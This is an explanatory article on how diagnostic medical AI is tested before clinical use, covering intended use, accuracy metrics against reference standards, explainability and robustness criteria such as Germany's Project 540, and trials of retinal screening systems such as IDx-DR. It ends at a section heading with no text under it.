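# Testing diagnostic AI for clinical use: accuracy, explanation and verification

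## Diagnostic AI and what must be shown before it is used

Diagnostic AI is software that uses a patient's medical data, such as a scan, a heart trace, laboratory values or written case notes, to name a disease or estimate risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps a public list of those that contain AI. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations on the list, including 42 from 1995 to 2015 and 331 in 2025. More than three quarters of the recent ones are in radiology. The list also includes devices that do not diagnose, such as software for planning radiotherapy. Lee and Youn warn that authorisation does not mean adoption, as the list does not show how many hospitals use these products.

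### What the system is for

What a developer has to show depends on the system's intended use, meaning the task, patients, users and setting for which the developer tests it and seeks approval. Hill (2024), in *AI in imaging*, explains that regulators match the evidence they ask for to the developer's claims, including those in advertising and social media posts. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, European regulators likewise focus on a system's medical purpose and clinical role, not the technique it uses.

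Most diagnostic AI has one of four roles. The most limited is marking, which the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, describes as software drawing a clinician's attention to parts of an image that may be abnormal, such as a possible nodule on a chest X-ray. Such software must not replace the radiologist's own review or recommend a diagnosis.

Triage software alerts named clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is waiting. Under the same regulations, it may not point to a location in the image or remove any scan from the queue. Scans that trigger no alert still get their usual reading. According to the FDA's *Product Classification* entry, the software provides no output from its analysis other than the alert.

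Other products suggest a diagnosis, for instance by rating how suspicious a breast lesion looks, but the clinician decides. The evidence required depends on what the product does. The maker of a marking or diagnostic aid has to show that clinicians read images better with it than without it. The maker of triage software has to show that the sorting works, for example that clinicians open urgent scans sooner.

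Finally, some systems are autonomous. The FDA authorised the first of these, IDx-DR, in April 2018. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports more than mild disease, no more than mild disease, or pictures too poor to use. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" means no physician reviews the images at the point of care, and that the result is a referral to a specialist, not a final diagnosis. eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* requires makers of retinal software to warn users that it provides only a screening diagnosis.

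### Learning from labelled cases

Most authorised products rely on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples instead of following handwritten rules. *The Quality and Utility of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Care* (Wehkamp, Krawczak and Schreiber, 2023) describes the method for physicians. Developers collect cases with known answers, such as X-rays with and without lung nodules, and feed them to a neural network, a program that passes each image through many layers of weighted sums. When the output differs from the label, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and it repeats this many times over the whole collection. If training has gone well, the network also gives the right output for new images. A person generally can't interpret the weights, because there are too many of them and they are too entangled.

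The labels usually come from experts. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that a panel of ophthalmologists graded over 128,000 images for one well-known retinal system of 2016. Labels can also come from outside the image. Hill gives the example of software trained on how fast patients' disease later progressed. Either way, the network learns to reproduce the labels, including any mistakes in them.

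A network flexible enough to learn the signs of a disease can also learn incidental features of how the images were collected. Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023), in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, describe a collection in which all the images of diseased patients come from one machine, identified by a label in the picture. A model could score perfectly by using the label. A cue like this, which goes with the diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, is called a shortcut. Good results on the training patients are no evidence that a model isn't using one, so the developer needs to test it on patients whose data were not used to build the system. The developer must split the data by patient, not just by image, because a person's two eyes resemble each other and a network trained on one has an advantage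 when tested on the other.

When labelled data are scarce, developers often use cross-validation. They split one dataset into equal parts, train the model on all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. The patients in each test are new to the model, but the test may still be too lenient because they come from the same source as the rest, often the same hospital and scanners. Hill cites a systematic review in which studies with an independent dataset reported much lower accuracy than studies with cross-validation. Chen and colleagues, who work at the FDA, also want developers to freeze the software before anyone opens the test data. A developer who keeps adjusting a model after seeing its test results is in effect training it on the test patients.

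### Counting right and wrong outputs

Scoring a system requires a reference standard, which is the best available independent way of establishing whether a patient has the disease. The maker of IDx-DR funded the trial that led to the system's authorisation, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). For the reference standard, certified photographers took a separate set of wider, stereoscopic pictures, and three readers at an outside centre graded them without knowing the software's output.

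Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy by this standard. The software flagged 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87%. It correctly left 556 of the other 621 unflagged, a specificity of about 90% (the published 90.7% corrects for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients). Both figures exclude 33 people whose photographs the software rejected, 10 of whom had the disease. Counting those 10 as misses would lower sensitivity to 83%. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found the same effect in routine use, where every sensitivity and specificity value fell once the analysis included patients without a readable picture.

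The choice of reference standard can change these numbers considerably. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed part of the gap to the reference standard, because the experts in the laboratory study had graded the same flat photographs as the software and so could miss swelling that only a stereoscopic view reveals. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarises a Dutch study in which three specialists graded patients' images by two schemes. The software's sensitivity was 91% by one scheme and 68% by the other.

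Most systems compute a score, then turn it into a yes or no by comparing it with a decision threshold. Suppose two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.6, and two healthy ones score 0.7 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags both ill patients and one healthy one, so sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 50%. At 0.8 it flags only one ill patient, so sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 100%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The four patients make four such pairs, and the ill patient scores higher in three, so the area is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. A system can have a high area and still use a poor threshold.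 Abràmoff and colleagues fixed the threshold for IDx-DR before testing it, so no one could choose a threshold after seeing which gave the best results.

A clinician seeing a flagged patient also needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. This value depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all people tested who have the disease. For example, a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity might be used to test 10,000 people.

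| | 1% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Missed | 10 | 200 |
| People without the disease | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| All flagged | 585 | 2,200 |
| Positive predictive value | about 15% | about 82% |

The software is the same in both columns. At 1% prevalence its 5% error rate falls on 9,900 healthy people, and the false alarms swamp the true ones. In general:

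positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In the IDx-DR trial, 173 of the 238 flagged patients (73%) had the disease, but so did nearly a quarter of everyone in the sample. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, the published sensitivity and specificity imply that about 33% of flagged patients would have it.

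When a disease is rare, a system can have a high negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who are free of the disease) even if it misses many cases. In the Dutch study, the value was 97% under the same scheme in which the software missed almost a third of the diseased patients. The table also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant when prevalence changes, but they often vary because patients in a specialist hospital tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

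### Comprehensible and verifiable

People want diagnostic systems to be comprehensible and verifiable, two properties that are easy to confuse. An output is comprehensible if a person can follow why the system produced it, and verifiable if a person can check that it is right. A system is verifiable if a person can check that it performs as its maker claims.

Suppose a clinic uses a points score to estimate a patient's risk of a stroke in the next ten years, with points for age, blood pressure and smoking. Any doctor can redo the sum and see exactly why a patient was rated high risk. But nobody can check the prediction during the appointment, and unless someone has followed up patients with known scores, nobody knows how accurate the score is in general. A neural network that draws a box on a chest X-ray and reports a nodule gives no reason that a person could follow. However, a radiologist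 can look inside the box and order a CT scan if in doubt, and a hospital can run the network on a thousand old cases and count its errors.

Researchers have often hoped that explanations would both help doctors verify a system's output and reassure patients. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argued that a system should explain its findings in detail, much as a radiologist writes a report, so that doctors could verify its decisions more easily. According to the same passage, an explanation may reassure patients without medical knowledge even if it gives them nothing to check. This calls for some caution, because reassurance is worth having only when the output is right.

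Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets them check the answer. Their example is a maze. Finding a way through is slow, but if software highlights a path, a person can trace it with a finger in seconds and spot any mistake. Fok and Weld also reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments to see whether people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation let them check the answer. In the other 24, the explanations usually showed which features had most influenced the output. Twenty-one of those 24 results showed no such gain, and in the remaining three, advice without an explanation produced the gain too.

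This pattern is weaker evidence for medicine than it appears. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, and all five successes involved mazes or question answering, which have right answers to find. The one clearly medical entry, on treating sepsis, is among the failures. Fok and Weld expect most medical tasks to be hard to check quickly, whatever the explanation.

How much a clinician can check also varies with the system's role. A radiologist can easily check a mark on an image by looking at the place it marks, but has to read the whole image to be sure that the software missed nothing. Hill describes systems that predict how a patient will fare after a stroke. An ordinary reading of the scan cannot show this, so clinicians have to wait for the outcome to confirm the prediction. When a system decides alone, no clinician checks each output, so the patient depends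 on the evidence about the system as a whole.

### The order of the tests

Testing normally moves from stored data towards care, because the early steps are cheap and put no patient at risk. Developers start with records of patients held back from training, then use records from other hospitals and later years. On the same records they can check whether the stated probabilities match observed rates and whether explanations, such as heatmaps, reflect how the model works. Next, clinicians read old cases with and without the system. The software then runs on live patients in a silent trial, with its output hidden from those treating them. Finally, clinicians act on the output in trials that follow what happens to patients. Many products do not go through all these stages. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024.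 It found that 24% had no clinical performance study, only 8% of the investigations followed patients forward in time, and 2% were randomised trials.

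## From general requirements to measurable test criteria

Regulators, clinicians and patients may all want medical AI to be explainable, but testers can't measure that until someone decides what counts as an explanation and how good it has to be. In *Künstliche Intelligenz auf dem Prüfstand*, Ma, Weicken and colleagues (2025) set out the steps, starting with requirements from the law, clinical practice and users. Testers restate each requirement as a quality criterion, which is a property of the AI model itself. A quality criterion becomes a test criterion only if a tool exists that can check it. Each test criterion then needs a metric, which produces the measurements used as evidence, and a reference value that those measurements must reach.

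A requirement can lose much of its meaning when it is turned into a measurable criterion. In an example from the same article, a doctor wants to follow a system's results, while patients want someone to explain the diagnosis in terms they understand. The tools for testing explainability mostly check whether a model relies on the features that specialists consider relevant. A model could pass such a test and still leave patients without an explanation they understand.

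### Project 540

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) commissioned the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin to develop test criteria for AI that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. BSI's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Diagnostic and Prognosis Systems* describes the work, Project 540, as a feasibility study. BSI expected European law to class such systems as high-risk, but no testing tools were in general use. The resulting report dates from 2024, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Evaluation of the Quality of AI Systems*.

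HHI reviewed the existing AI methods and training data, developed quality characteristics for both, and wrote requirement profiles for safety, explainability and performance. It then tested AI methods against the profiles and revised the profiles after clinical and technical feedback. Ma and colleagues, who work at HHI, list four test criteria from the project.

| Criterion | What the tester measures |
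|---|---|
| Performance | How well the model does on unaltered data |
| Robustness | How well it does on data with added disturbances |
| Uncertainty | The probabilities it states, and how much its output varies over repeated runs |
| Explainability | What its predictions depend on, for example whether it uses known medical concepts |

A tester can estimate a model's uncertainty by running it several times on the same input and switching off a random part of the network each time, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. If the output changes a lot from run to run, the prediction is uncertain.

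Testers can measure each criterion under several conditions, such as different subgroups of the data or rare special cases. When a measurement is better than its reference value, the model gets a set number of points, which count toward a total. Users can change the weights to suit their needs.

Neither BSI's summary nor the article by Ma and colleagues gives the reference values or the ECG models' scores. They support the claim that a team can write such a profile and test models against it, but they don't show that a model with a high total score is safer for patients. "Safety" is one of BSI's three headings but isn't among the four criteria. Robustness and uncertainty are presumably meant to cover it, but both describe the model's output and don't measure harm.

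Revising the profiles after the tests made sense here because the aim was to find out which criteria work. It would be a problem in an approval test, because the pass marks could drift towards what existing models already achieve.

### Making "robust" measurable

A robustness test has to specify the disturbances and their strength. *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (2026), for example, adds noise from a separate recording of moving electrodes to PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second ECGs from 18,869 patients. The strength of the noise follows a distribution estimated from real recordings that were too poor to analyse, which is better than choosing it arbitrarily.

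This choice also determines what counts as a good result. A good model should still give the right diagnosis when the noise is mild, but when it is as bad as this, it may be right to reject the recording. The study tests both classification and rejection. A requirement that the model be "robust to noise" doesn't specify whether it should diagnose or reject.

The added noise isn't fully realistic either. The study reuses a two-channel noise recording across the ECG's twelve leads (views of the heart from different angles), scaling the noise separately for each lead. In a real patient, one loose electrode disturbs several leads in related ways, because devices calculate some leads from others.

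Testers could instead use naturally noisy recordings. Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, found notes about noise or a drifting baseline on roughly 22% of PTB-XL recordings and suggested that these notes could help build robustness tests. The disturbances would be real, but without a clean copy of the same heartbeats, testers would find it hard to tell whether the noise or the patient's condition caused an error.

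### Making "explainable" measurable

*Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2023) gives a detailed example of an explainability test. It uses Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Ma and colleagues also give as Project 540's example of an explainability method. The test checks whether a model uses the rules that cardiologists use. One such rule is that in complete left bundle branch block, where the electrical signal reaches part of the heart late, the QRS complex (the tall spike in each heartbeat) lasts at least 120 milliseconds.

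To see whether a model uses this sign, the tester collects ECGs with a wide QRS complex and random ECGs without one, and records the activity each group produces in one layer of the network. The tester then trains a simple classifier to distinguish the groups by this activity, which gives a direction in the layer that represents "wide QRS". Next, the tester calculates whether a small shift in that direction would raise the model's score for the disease. The TCAV score is the share of cases in which it would. A score near 0.5 means that the shift would raise the disease score about as often as it would lower it.

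Wagner and colleagues trained ten copies of each model from different starting points and fitted ten concept directions for each copy, which gave 100 scores per concept, layer and diagnosis. They counted a concept as consistently used only under these conditions:

- the classifier told the two groups apart with more than 70% accuracy
- the middle half of the 100 scores spanned less than 0.25
- that middle range did not include 0.5

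They report that, by this standard, the models consistently used expert rules for all the diseases examined. The concepts also included age over 75 and female sex, so the same method can be used to check whether the models rely on a patient's background.

Heatmaps are a more common kind of explanation, but Wagner and colleagues found that four popular ways of making them gave different pictures for the same model. To choose between them, they trained models on a task where the right place to look is known. The models had to report the height of one wave in each lead, so a good heatmap should highlight that wave in that lead. For the lead, the metric is

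share in the right lead = amount highlighted in the right lead / sum of the amounts in all twelve leads

If the right lead has 6 units and each of the other eleven has 1, the share is 6/17, or about 0.35. An even spread would give about 0.08. For timing, the strongest highlighting had to fall around the right wave.

Wagner and colleagues write that only one method, saliency, met the timing condition in all six experiments. Yet they say in the caption to the same results that all the methods gave more weight to the QRS complex than to the wave in question. An accurate heatmap could also fail this condition, because a model may use the QRS complex as a reference point for locating other parts of the heartbeat. They then used saliency as the best of the four methods, which is sensible for research but a weaker standard than being good enough to audit a medical device.

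### Broader frameworks

Fraunhofer HHI's *New Guideline for AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes FUTURE-AI as a guideline for developing and deploying trustworthy AI tools. FUTURE-AI has six principles (fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability) and 30 recommended practices. Its list of principles is wider than Project 540's, but the recommended practices are mainly instructions to developers. A tester still needs a metric and a pass mark to judge whether following a practice has worked.

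A focus group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Health Organization (WHO) organised its evaluation framework by stage instead. As Ma and colleagues summarise it, evaluators first examine what the system is for and why the problem calls for AI. They then test the model on stored data, study it in clinical trials, and keep monitoring it once hospitals use it. They consider ethics and costs at every stage. Project 540's four criteria fit almost entirely into the second stage, testing on stored data, so a model could do well on all of them before anyone had checked whether it helps patients.

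The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national metrology institute, focuses on data quality. Katinka Becker of PTB describes its METRIC framework, which splits data quality into separate dimensions, and its work in TEF-Health, an EU project that provides testing facilities for medical AI. Testers can calculate metrics for some dimensions but need questionnaires for others. For example, up to two cardiologists validated the diagnostic statements in the PTB-XL dataset, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Medical Time Series*. A tester could count how many recordings had a second reader, but would have to ask how the readers worked and handled disagreements.

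Even the basic list of criteria varies. Schaeffter (2024) names robustness, accuracy, security and explainability as the requirements for certifying AI quality. Project 540's four criteria include uncertainty but not security.

López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, searched the literature up to February 2026 and found 46 frameworks, which they scored against ten UNESCO ethical principles. About 70% addressed transparency and explainability, but only 24.4% addressed human oversight and 33.3% adaptive governance (broadly, rules and supervision that keep up as the technology changes). Only 11.4% met the review's standard for methodological rigour, which included validation suited to the intended use. To be rated "complete", a framework had to require testing on independent outside data and address how the study had selected its patients.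 A framework was rated "inadequate" if it allowed a split of the original dataset to count as proof that a model would work elsewhere.

The gap in human oversight matters, because most diagnostic AI leaves the decision to a clinician. Still, the percentages probably make the field look worse than it is. Most of the frameworks are guidelines on how to report a study, and 88% are meant for research. There is little reason for a guideline on reporting accuracy to cover who supervises the software in a hospital. The review also scored only what the documents cover, so its results don't show how well hospitals that use them supervise their systems.

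### Who sets the pass mark

Ma and colleagues describe a scheme in which a reference value can come from a gold standard or a panel of experts. Wagner and colleagues chose their own cut-offs, such as 70% accuracy for the concept classifier. These cut-offs help separate a steady pattern from noise, but they have no direct link to patient outcomes.

Standards bodies can at least specify how testers measure performance. DIN's *KI-gestützte medizinische Geräte* (2025), a draft standard on software for analysing lung images, covers methods for testing performance. A shared method makes products comparable, but someone still has to decide what level of performance is good enough.

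Test criteria can also be based on harm. Gesundheitsindustrie BW, a German health industry website, reports on researchers who want performance metrics to reflect risk, in line with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Suppose 10,000 people take a test for a disease that 100 of them have. System A misses 10 cases and raises 495 false alarms, while system B misses 20 and raises 198. If a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms, A's errors do as much harm as 695 false alarms and B's as much as 598, so B is better. If a missed case is as bad as 50 false alarms, the totals are 995 and 1,198, so A is better. The two systems do equal harm if a missed case is as bad as about 30 false alarms.

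Whether the right figure is 20 or 50 depends on how dangerous the disease is, how unpleasant the follow-up is, and how people weigh the two, so more testing can't settle it. Clinicians and patients can judge this better than the developer, who also has an interest in a pass mark the product can reach.

The rules for counting results matter as much as the target. The IDx-DR trial set a sensitivity target of 85% in advance, and the software would have fallen short if the trial had counted diseased patients with unreadable photographs as missed cases.

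### Passing without being safe

A model can meet a checklist and still be dangerous, partly because points are added up across criteria. Suppose a profile gives 4 points for performance, 3 for robustness, 2 for explainability and 1 for uncertainty. A model that gets no points for robustness can still score 7 out of 10, even though it may misread the ECG of any patient who moves. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent this, so it seems a better basis for approval than a total.

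Another weakness of explainability tests is that they only check for what the tester thought to include. Ma and colleagues show a heatmap for a skin cancer model that responds to both the mole and a measuring scale in the photograph. Doctors look for irregular borders when they suspect melanoma, and a concept test could confirm that a model does too. But the model might pass that test and still use the scale, which testers would have to suspect before they could test for it. Heatmaps can help them find such cues. Ma and colleagues also describe a procedure in which developers identify an unwanted cue, locate it inside the model, train the model to ignore it, and check that the model still performs well.

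Questionnaires depend on the honesty and knowledge of whoever fills them in. Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues (2022) tried one out on three medical AI tools in *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*. A questionnaire can reveal that a developer has no answer to an important question, such as which patients the training data came from, but a good answer still needs checking against the data.

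A useful system can also fail a test that requires it to agree with known rules. Wagner and colleagues cite models that detect signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in an ECG taken while the rhythm is normal. Cardiologists can't do this by eye, so there may be no expert rule to compare the model with. Ma and colleagues argue that using AI whose workings no one can follow is neither legally feasible nor ethically desirable, although they acknowledge the objection that medical decisions made without AI aren't always transparent either. The objection seems strong here. Strictly requiring agreement with known rules would exclude such a model, even though follow-up with longer heart monitoring could show how often its predictions are right.

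## Measuring accuracy against a reference standard

An accuracy study scores a system against a reference standard. The score can overstate the system's accuracy, for example if the patients are too easy to diagnose or if someone adjusts the software after seeing the answers. Investigators therefore try to settle almost everything about the study before they run the system.

### From intended use to a single run

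An accuracy study starts from the software's intended use, which determines who belongs in the study and what the reference standard has to establish. The FDA file reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* limits the software to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and are photographed with one model of camera. A study of patients already being treated for retinopathy would be poor evidence of the software's accuracy in this group.

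An accuracy result can be nearly useless if the reference standard measures something other than the condition the software is meant to detect. *Fundus camera and artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening* describes a study in a São Paulo shelter where a specialist judged whether each eye had any abnormality, not just diabetic retinopathy. The software flagged 18 of the 70 abnormal eyes, a sensitivity of 26%, but a clinic can't tell from this how many cases of diabetic retinopathy the software would miss.

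The next step is to enrol patients, including people with early disease and people with other conditions that resemble it, because ordinary clinics see both. Comparing only people with advanced disease from a specialist clinic and healthy volunteers is a poor test, because almost any system can tell those groups apart. In *Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)*, a review of 30 frameworks, Chew and Ngiam (2026) call for a fair spread of disease severity and of alternative diagnoses. Enrolling every eligible patient who comes to the clinic is a simple way to achieve this.

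Investigators then have to establish the correct diagnoses independently of the labels the model learned from. Suppose developers train a chest X-ray model on radiologists' reports and test it against more reports from the same department. If those radiologists tend to overlook nodules behind the heart, the model learns to overlook them too, and the test counts its misses as correct. CT scans would reveal the missed nodules. Chew and Ngiam add that the time between the model's test and the reference test should be suitably short, since a disease can develop or clear up in between.

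*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) compared two reference standards for testing a version of IDx-DR adapted to a cheaper handheld camera. The software's sensitivity per eye was 97.3% when experts graded the same handheld photographs, but 79.6% when the same reading centre used wider stereoscopic pictures and cross-sectional scans of the retina. The handheld camera covers a smaller area, so the experts and the software missed the same disease outside the frame. The software missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, and the experts who saw only the handheld photographs missed the same 14.

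Before the test, the developer locks the model and its decision threshold and checks that no test patient appeared in the training data. Chen and colleagues note that a neural network can memorise a small training set even when the labels are random.

Investigators should run the locked system once on all the patients, follow an analysis plan written beforehand, and report every figure with a confidence interval. Changing the threshold after the test can make the system look more accurate than it is. If the threshold is 0.50 and one ill patient scores 0.48, lowering it to 0.47 would count that patient as correctly detected, but the next ill patient might score 0.45 and still be missed.

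### How many patients

A 95% confidence interval shows how far a result might be from the true value because of chance in who took part. For a sensitivity p measured on n diseased patients, the margin on either side is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

so the number of diseased patients needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

To measure a sensitivity near 90% to within 3 percentage points, investigators need 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0009, or about 385 diseased patients. If 1% of the people tested have the disease, investigators have to enrol about 38,500 people to find that many.

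| Margin | Diseased patients needed | People to enrol at 1% prevalence | People to enrol at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 139 | 13,900 | 695 |
| 3 points | 385 | 38,500 | 1,925 |
| 1 point | 3,458 | 345,800 | 17,290 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many patients. When the disease is rare, specificity is much easier to measure precisely than sensitivity, because nearly everyone enrolled is healthy. The São Paulo study included only six normal eyes, too few for a precise estimate of specificity. The software correctly classified two of them, so the estimated specificity was 33%, with a confidence interval from 10% to 70%.

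### Enriched samples

Few investigators can enrol 38,500 people, so many enrich the sample by recruiting patients who are likely to have the disease. This raises the positive predictive value above its value in a clinic, and it can also change sensitivity. Suppose a system detects every severe case and 80% of mild ones. Its sensitivity is 90% in a study where half the diseased patients have severe disease, but 84% in a clinic where only a fifth do.

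Partway through the IDx-DR trial, Abràmoff and colleagues began to seek out people with poorly controlled blood sugar. In the main analysis, 32% of the patients recruited this way had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 19% of the rest. The analysis plan corrected specificity for the targeted recruitment but not sensitivity. All 25 patients whom the software missed had retinopathy grades at the lower end of the scale, so its sensitivity would tend to be higher in a sample with more severe disease. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of blood sugar on sensitivity, but 198 diseased patients may be too few to detect a modest one.

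### Reader studies

Investigators use a reader study to test software that advises clinicians. Typically, each clinician reads the same past cases twice, with and without the software, several weeks apart so that they forget the images. Half start with the software and half without it, to balance out any effect of practice.

Suppose five radiologists each read 200 scans both ways. That gives 1,000 pairs of readings, but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. One radiologist may gain a lot from the software and another nothing, and a single confusing scan may mislead all five. Since the result is supposed to apply to other radiologists and other patients, the analysis has to treat both the readers and the cases as samples. Roughly,

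variance of the average gain = reader variance / readers + case variance / cases + remaining variance / (readers × cases)

Suppose the software raises sensitivity by 4 percentage points on average, but the gain varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 6 points. With five radiologists, this variation alone gives a standard error of 6/√5, or 2.7 points. The 95% interval then runs from about −1 to 9 points, however many scans they read, so the software might not help radiologists in general. An analysis that ignored this variation could show a clear benefit from the same data. With 20 radiologists, the margin of error from this variation falls to 2.6 points, and the benefit is clearer.

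Enrichment can also change how readers judge scans in these studies. Those who notice that a third of the scans show cancer may call more scans positive than they would at work.

### The IDx-DR trial

In one of the stricter accuracy studies of a diagnostic system, published in 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten US primary care practices to test IDx-DR. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training, much as they would in normal use. An outside company locked the software and kept its maker away from the images and results until the database closed. Neither the expert readers nor the statisticians knew the software's outputs, and there were no interim analyses.

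The pass marks are less simple than they look. The FDA file gives thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the formal statistical test was whether the trial could rule out values below 75% and 77.5%. The higher figures were the performance assumed in planning the trial. The usual formula for the number of diseased patients is

n = (1.96 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 1.04 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

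Here p₀ is the value to rule out and p₁ is the assumed true value. The 1.96 gives a system only as good as p₀ at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and the 1.04 gives a system as good as p₁ an 85% chance. With p₀ = 75% and p₁ = 85%, the formula gives 149 patients, the number the investigators planned for.

The measured sensitivity was 87.2%, with an interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. The whole interval is well above 75%, but it includes values below 85%, such as 83%. If the true sensitivity was 87%, showing that it was above 85% would have required about 2,750 patients with the disease. Using 75% as the threshold was a reasonable compromise, but the trial did not prove that the true sensitivity exceeded 85%, even though the estimate did.

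The main analysis included 819 of the 900 patients. Eight did not complete the procedures, 40 had no complete grading from the reading centre, and the software rejected the photographs of 33. (Parts of the FDA file give 35 and 38 for the last two groups.) Of the 73 who completed the procedures but were not in the analysis, nearly half had clouded lenses or lenses that the readers couldn't grade, compared with 10% of those analysed. Black patients made up 47% of the 73 but 28% of those analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference in race, although a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

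To test the effect of the missing gradings, the researchers assumed that the software was wrong about all 40 ungraded patients. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, so the trial still ruled out a sensitivity of 75%. However, this calculation leaves out patients whose photographs were rejected. Ten of them had the disease, and counting them as misses too would lower sensitivity to roughly 77%, so the trial could no longer rule out 75%.

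That is a harsh way to count, because under the FDA labelling, clinics should retest or refer anyone who gets no result. Still, investigators should report rejected images, since rejections can hide difficult cases. Chen and colleagues give the example of two products with the same diagnostic algorithm. The one that rejects more images may appear more accurate only because it excludes more of the hard cases.

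A smaller study tested whether IDx-DR gave consistent results. Operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras, and the software gave the same output every time for 23 of them. A study like this is cheap because it needs no reference standard, but it can't detect a system that is consistently wrong.

### Later eye-screening systems

*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of AEYE-DS, a competitor to IDx-DR. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS. The table compares the per-patient results from these studies with those for IDx-DR and its handheld successor.

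| System and camera | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, desktop | 87% (82–91%) | 91% (88–93%) |
| IDx-DR successor, handheld | 82% (lower limit 77%) | 82% (lower limit 78%) |
| AEYE-DS, desktop | 93% (83–97%) | 91% (88–94%) |
| AEYE-DS, handheld, first study | 92% (79–97%) | 94% (90–96%) |
| AEYE-DS, handheld, second study | 93% (80–97%) | 89% (85–92%) |

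Dvey-Aharon and colleagues claim that AEYE-DS is more sensitive than IDx-DR, but the evidence for this is weak. According to Innolitics, the desktop analysis included only 57 diseased patients, so chance could easily explain a difference of 6 points. The two systems were also tested on different patients. The goals for AEYE-DS were 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. All the estimates exceed them, but in both handheld studies the lower confidence limit for sensitivity is below 82%. The total of over 1,200 patients includes only about 900 different people, because the first handheld study photographed 317 participants from the desktop study again.

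A trial of EyeArt had 655 participants. Innolitics gives EyeArt's sensitivity as 93% to 100% and its specificity as 85% to 92%, depending on the patient group.

The handheld successor to IDx-DR is less sensitive than the original (81.5% versus 87.2%), but Abràmoff and colleagues argue that it could still find more disease because more clinics could afford it. At those sensitivities, it finds more cases if it reaches at least 7% more patients. The argument is sound if the additional patients would otherwise go unexamined, but weaker if clinics that could use the desktop camera switch to the handheld one. The trial didn't measure how many clinics would adopt the system.

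Independent comparisons on the same patients avoid many of these problems. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Owen (2025) tested eight commercial systems in the English screening programme and reported high sensitivity for medium-risk and high-risk disease, with similar performance across population groups. According to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare*, the systems processed 1.2 million images, and the companies had no access to the data or the human gradings.

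This is stronger evidence than a maker's own trial, but it has two limitations. Only eight of the 25 invited companies took part, possibly those most confident in their products. The reference standard was the programme's usual human grading of the images, so disease outside the photographs would not count as a miss.

### What STARD-AI adds

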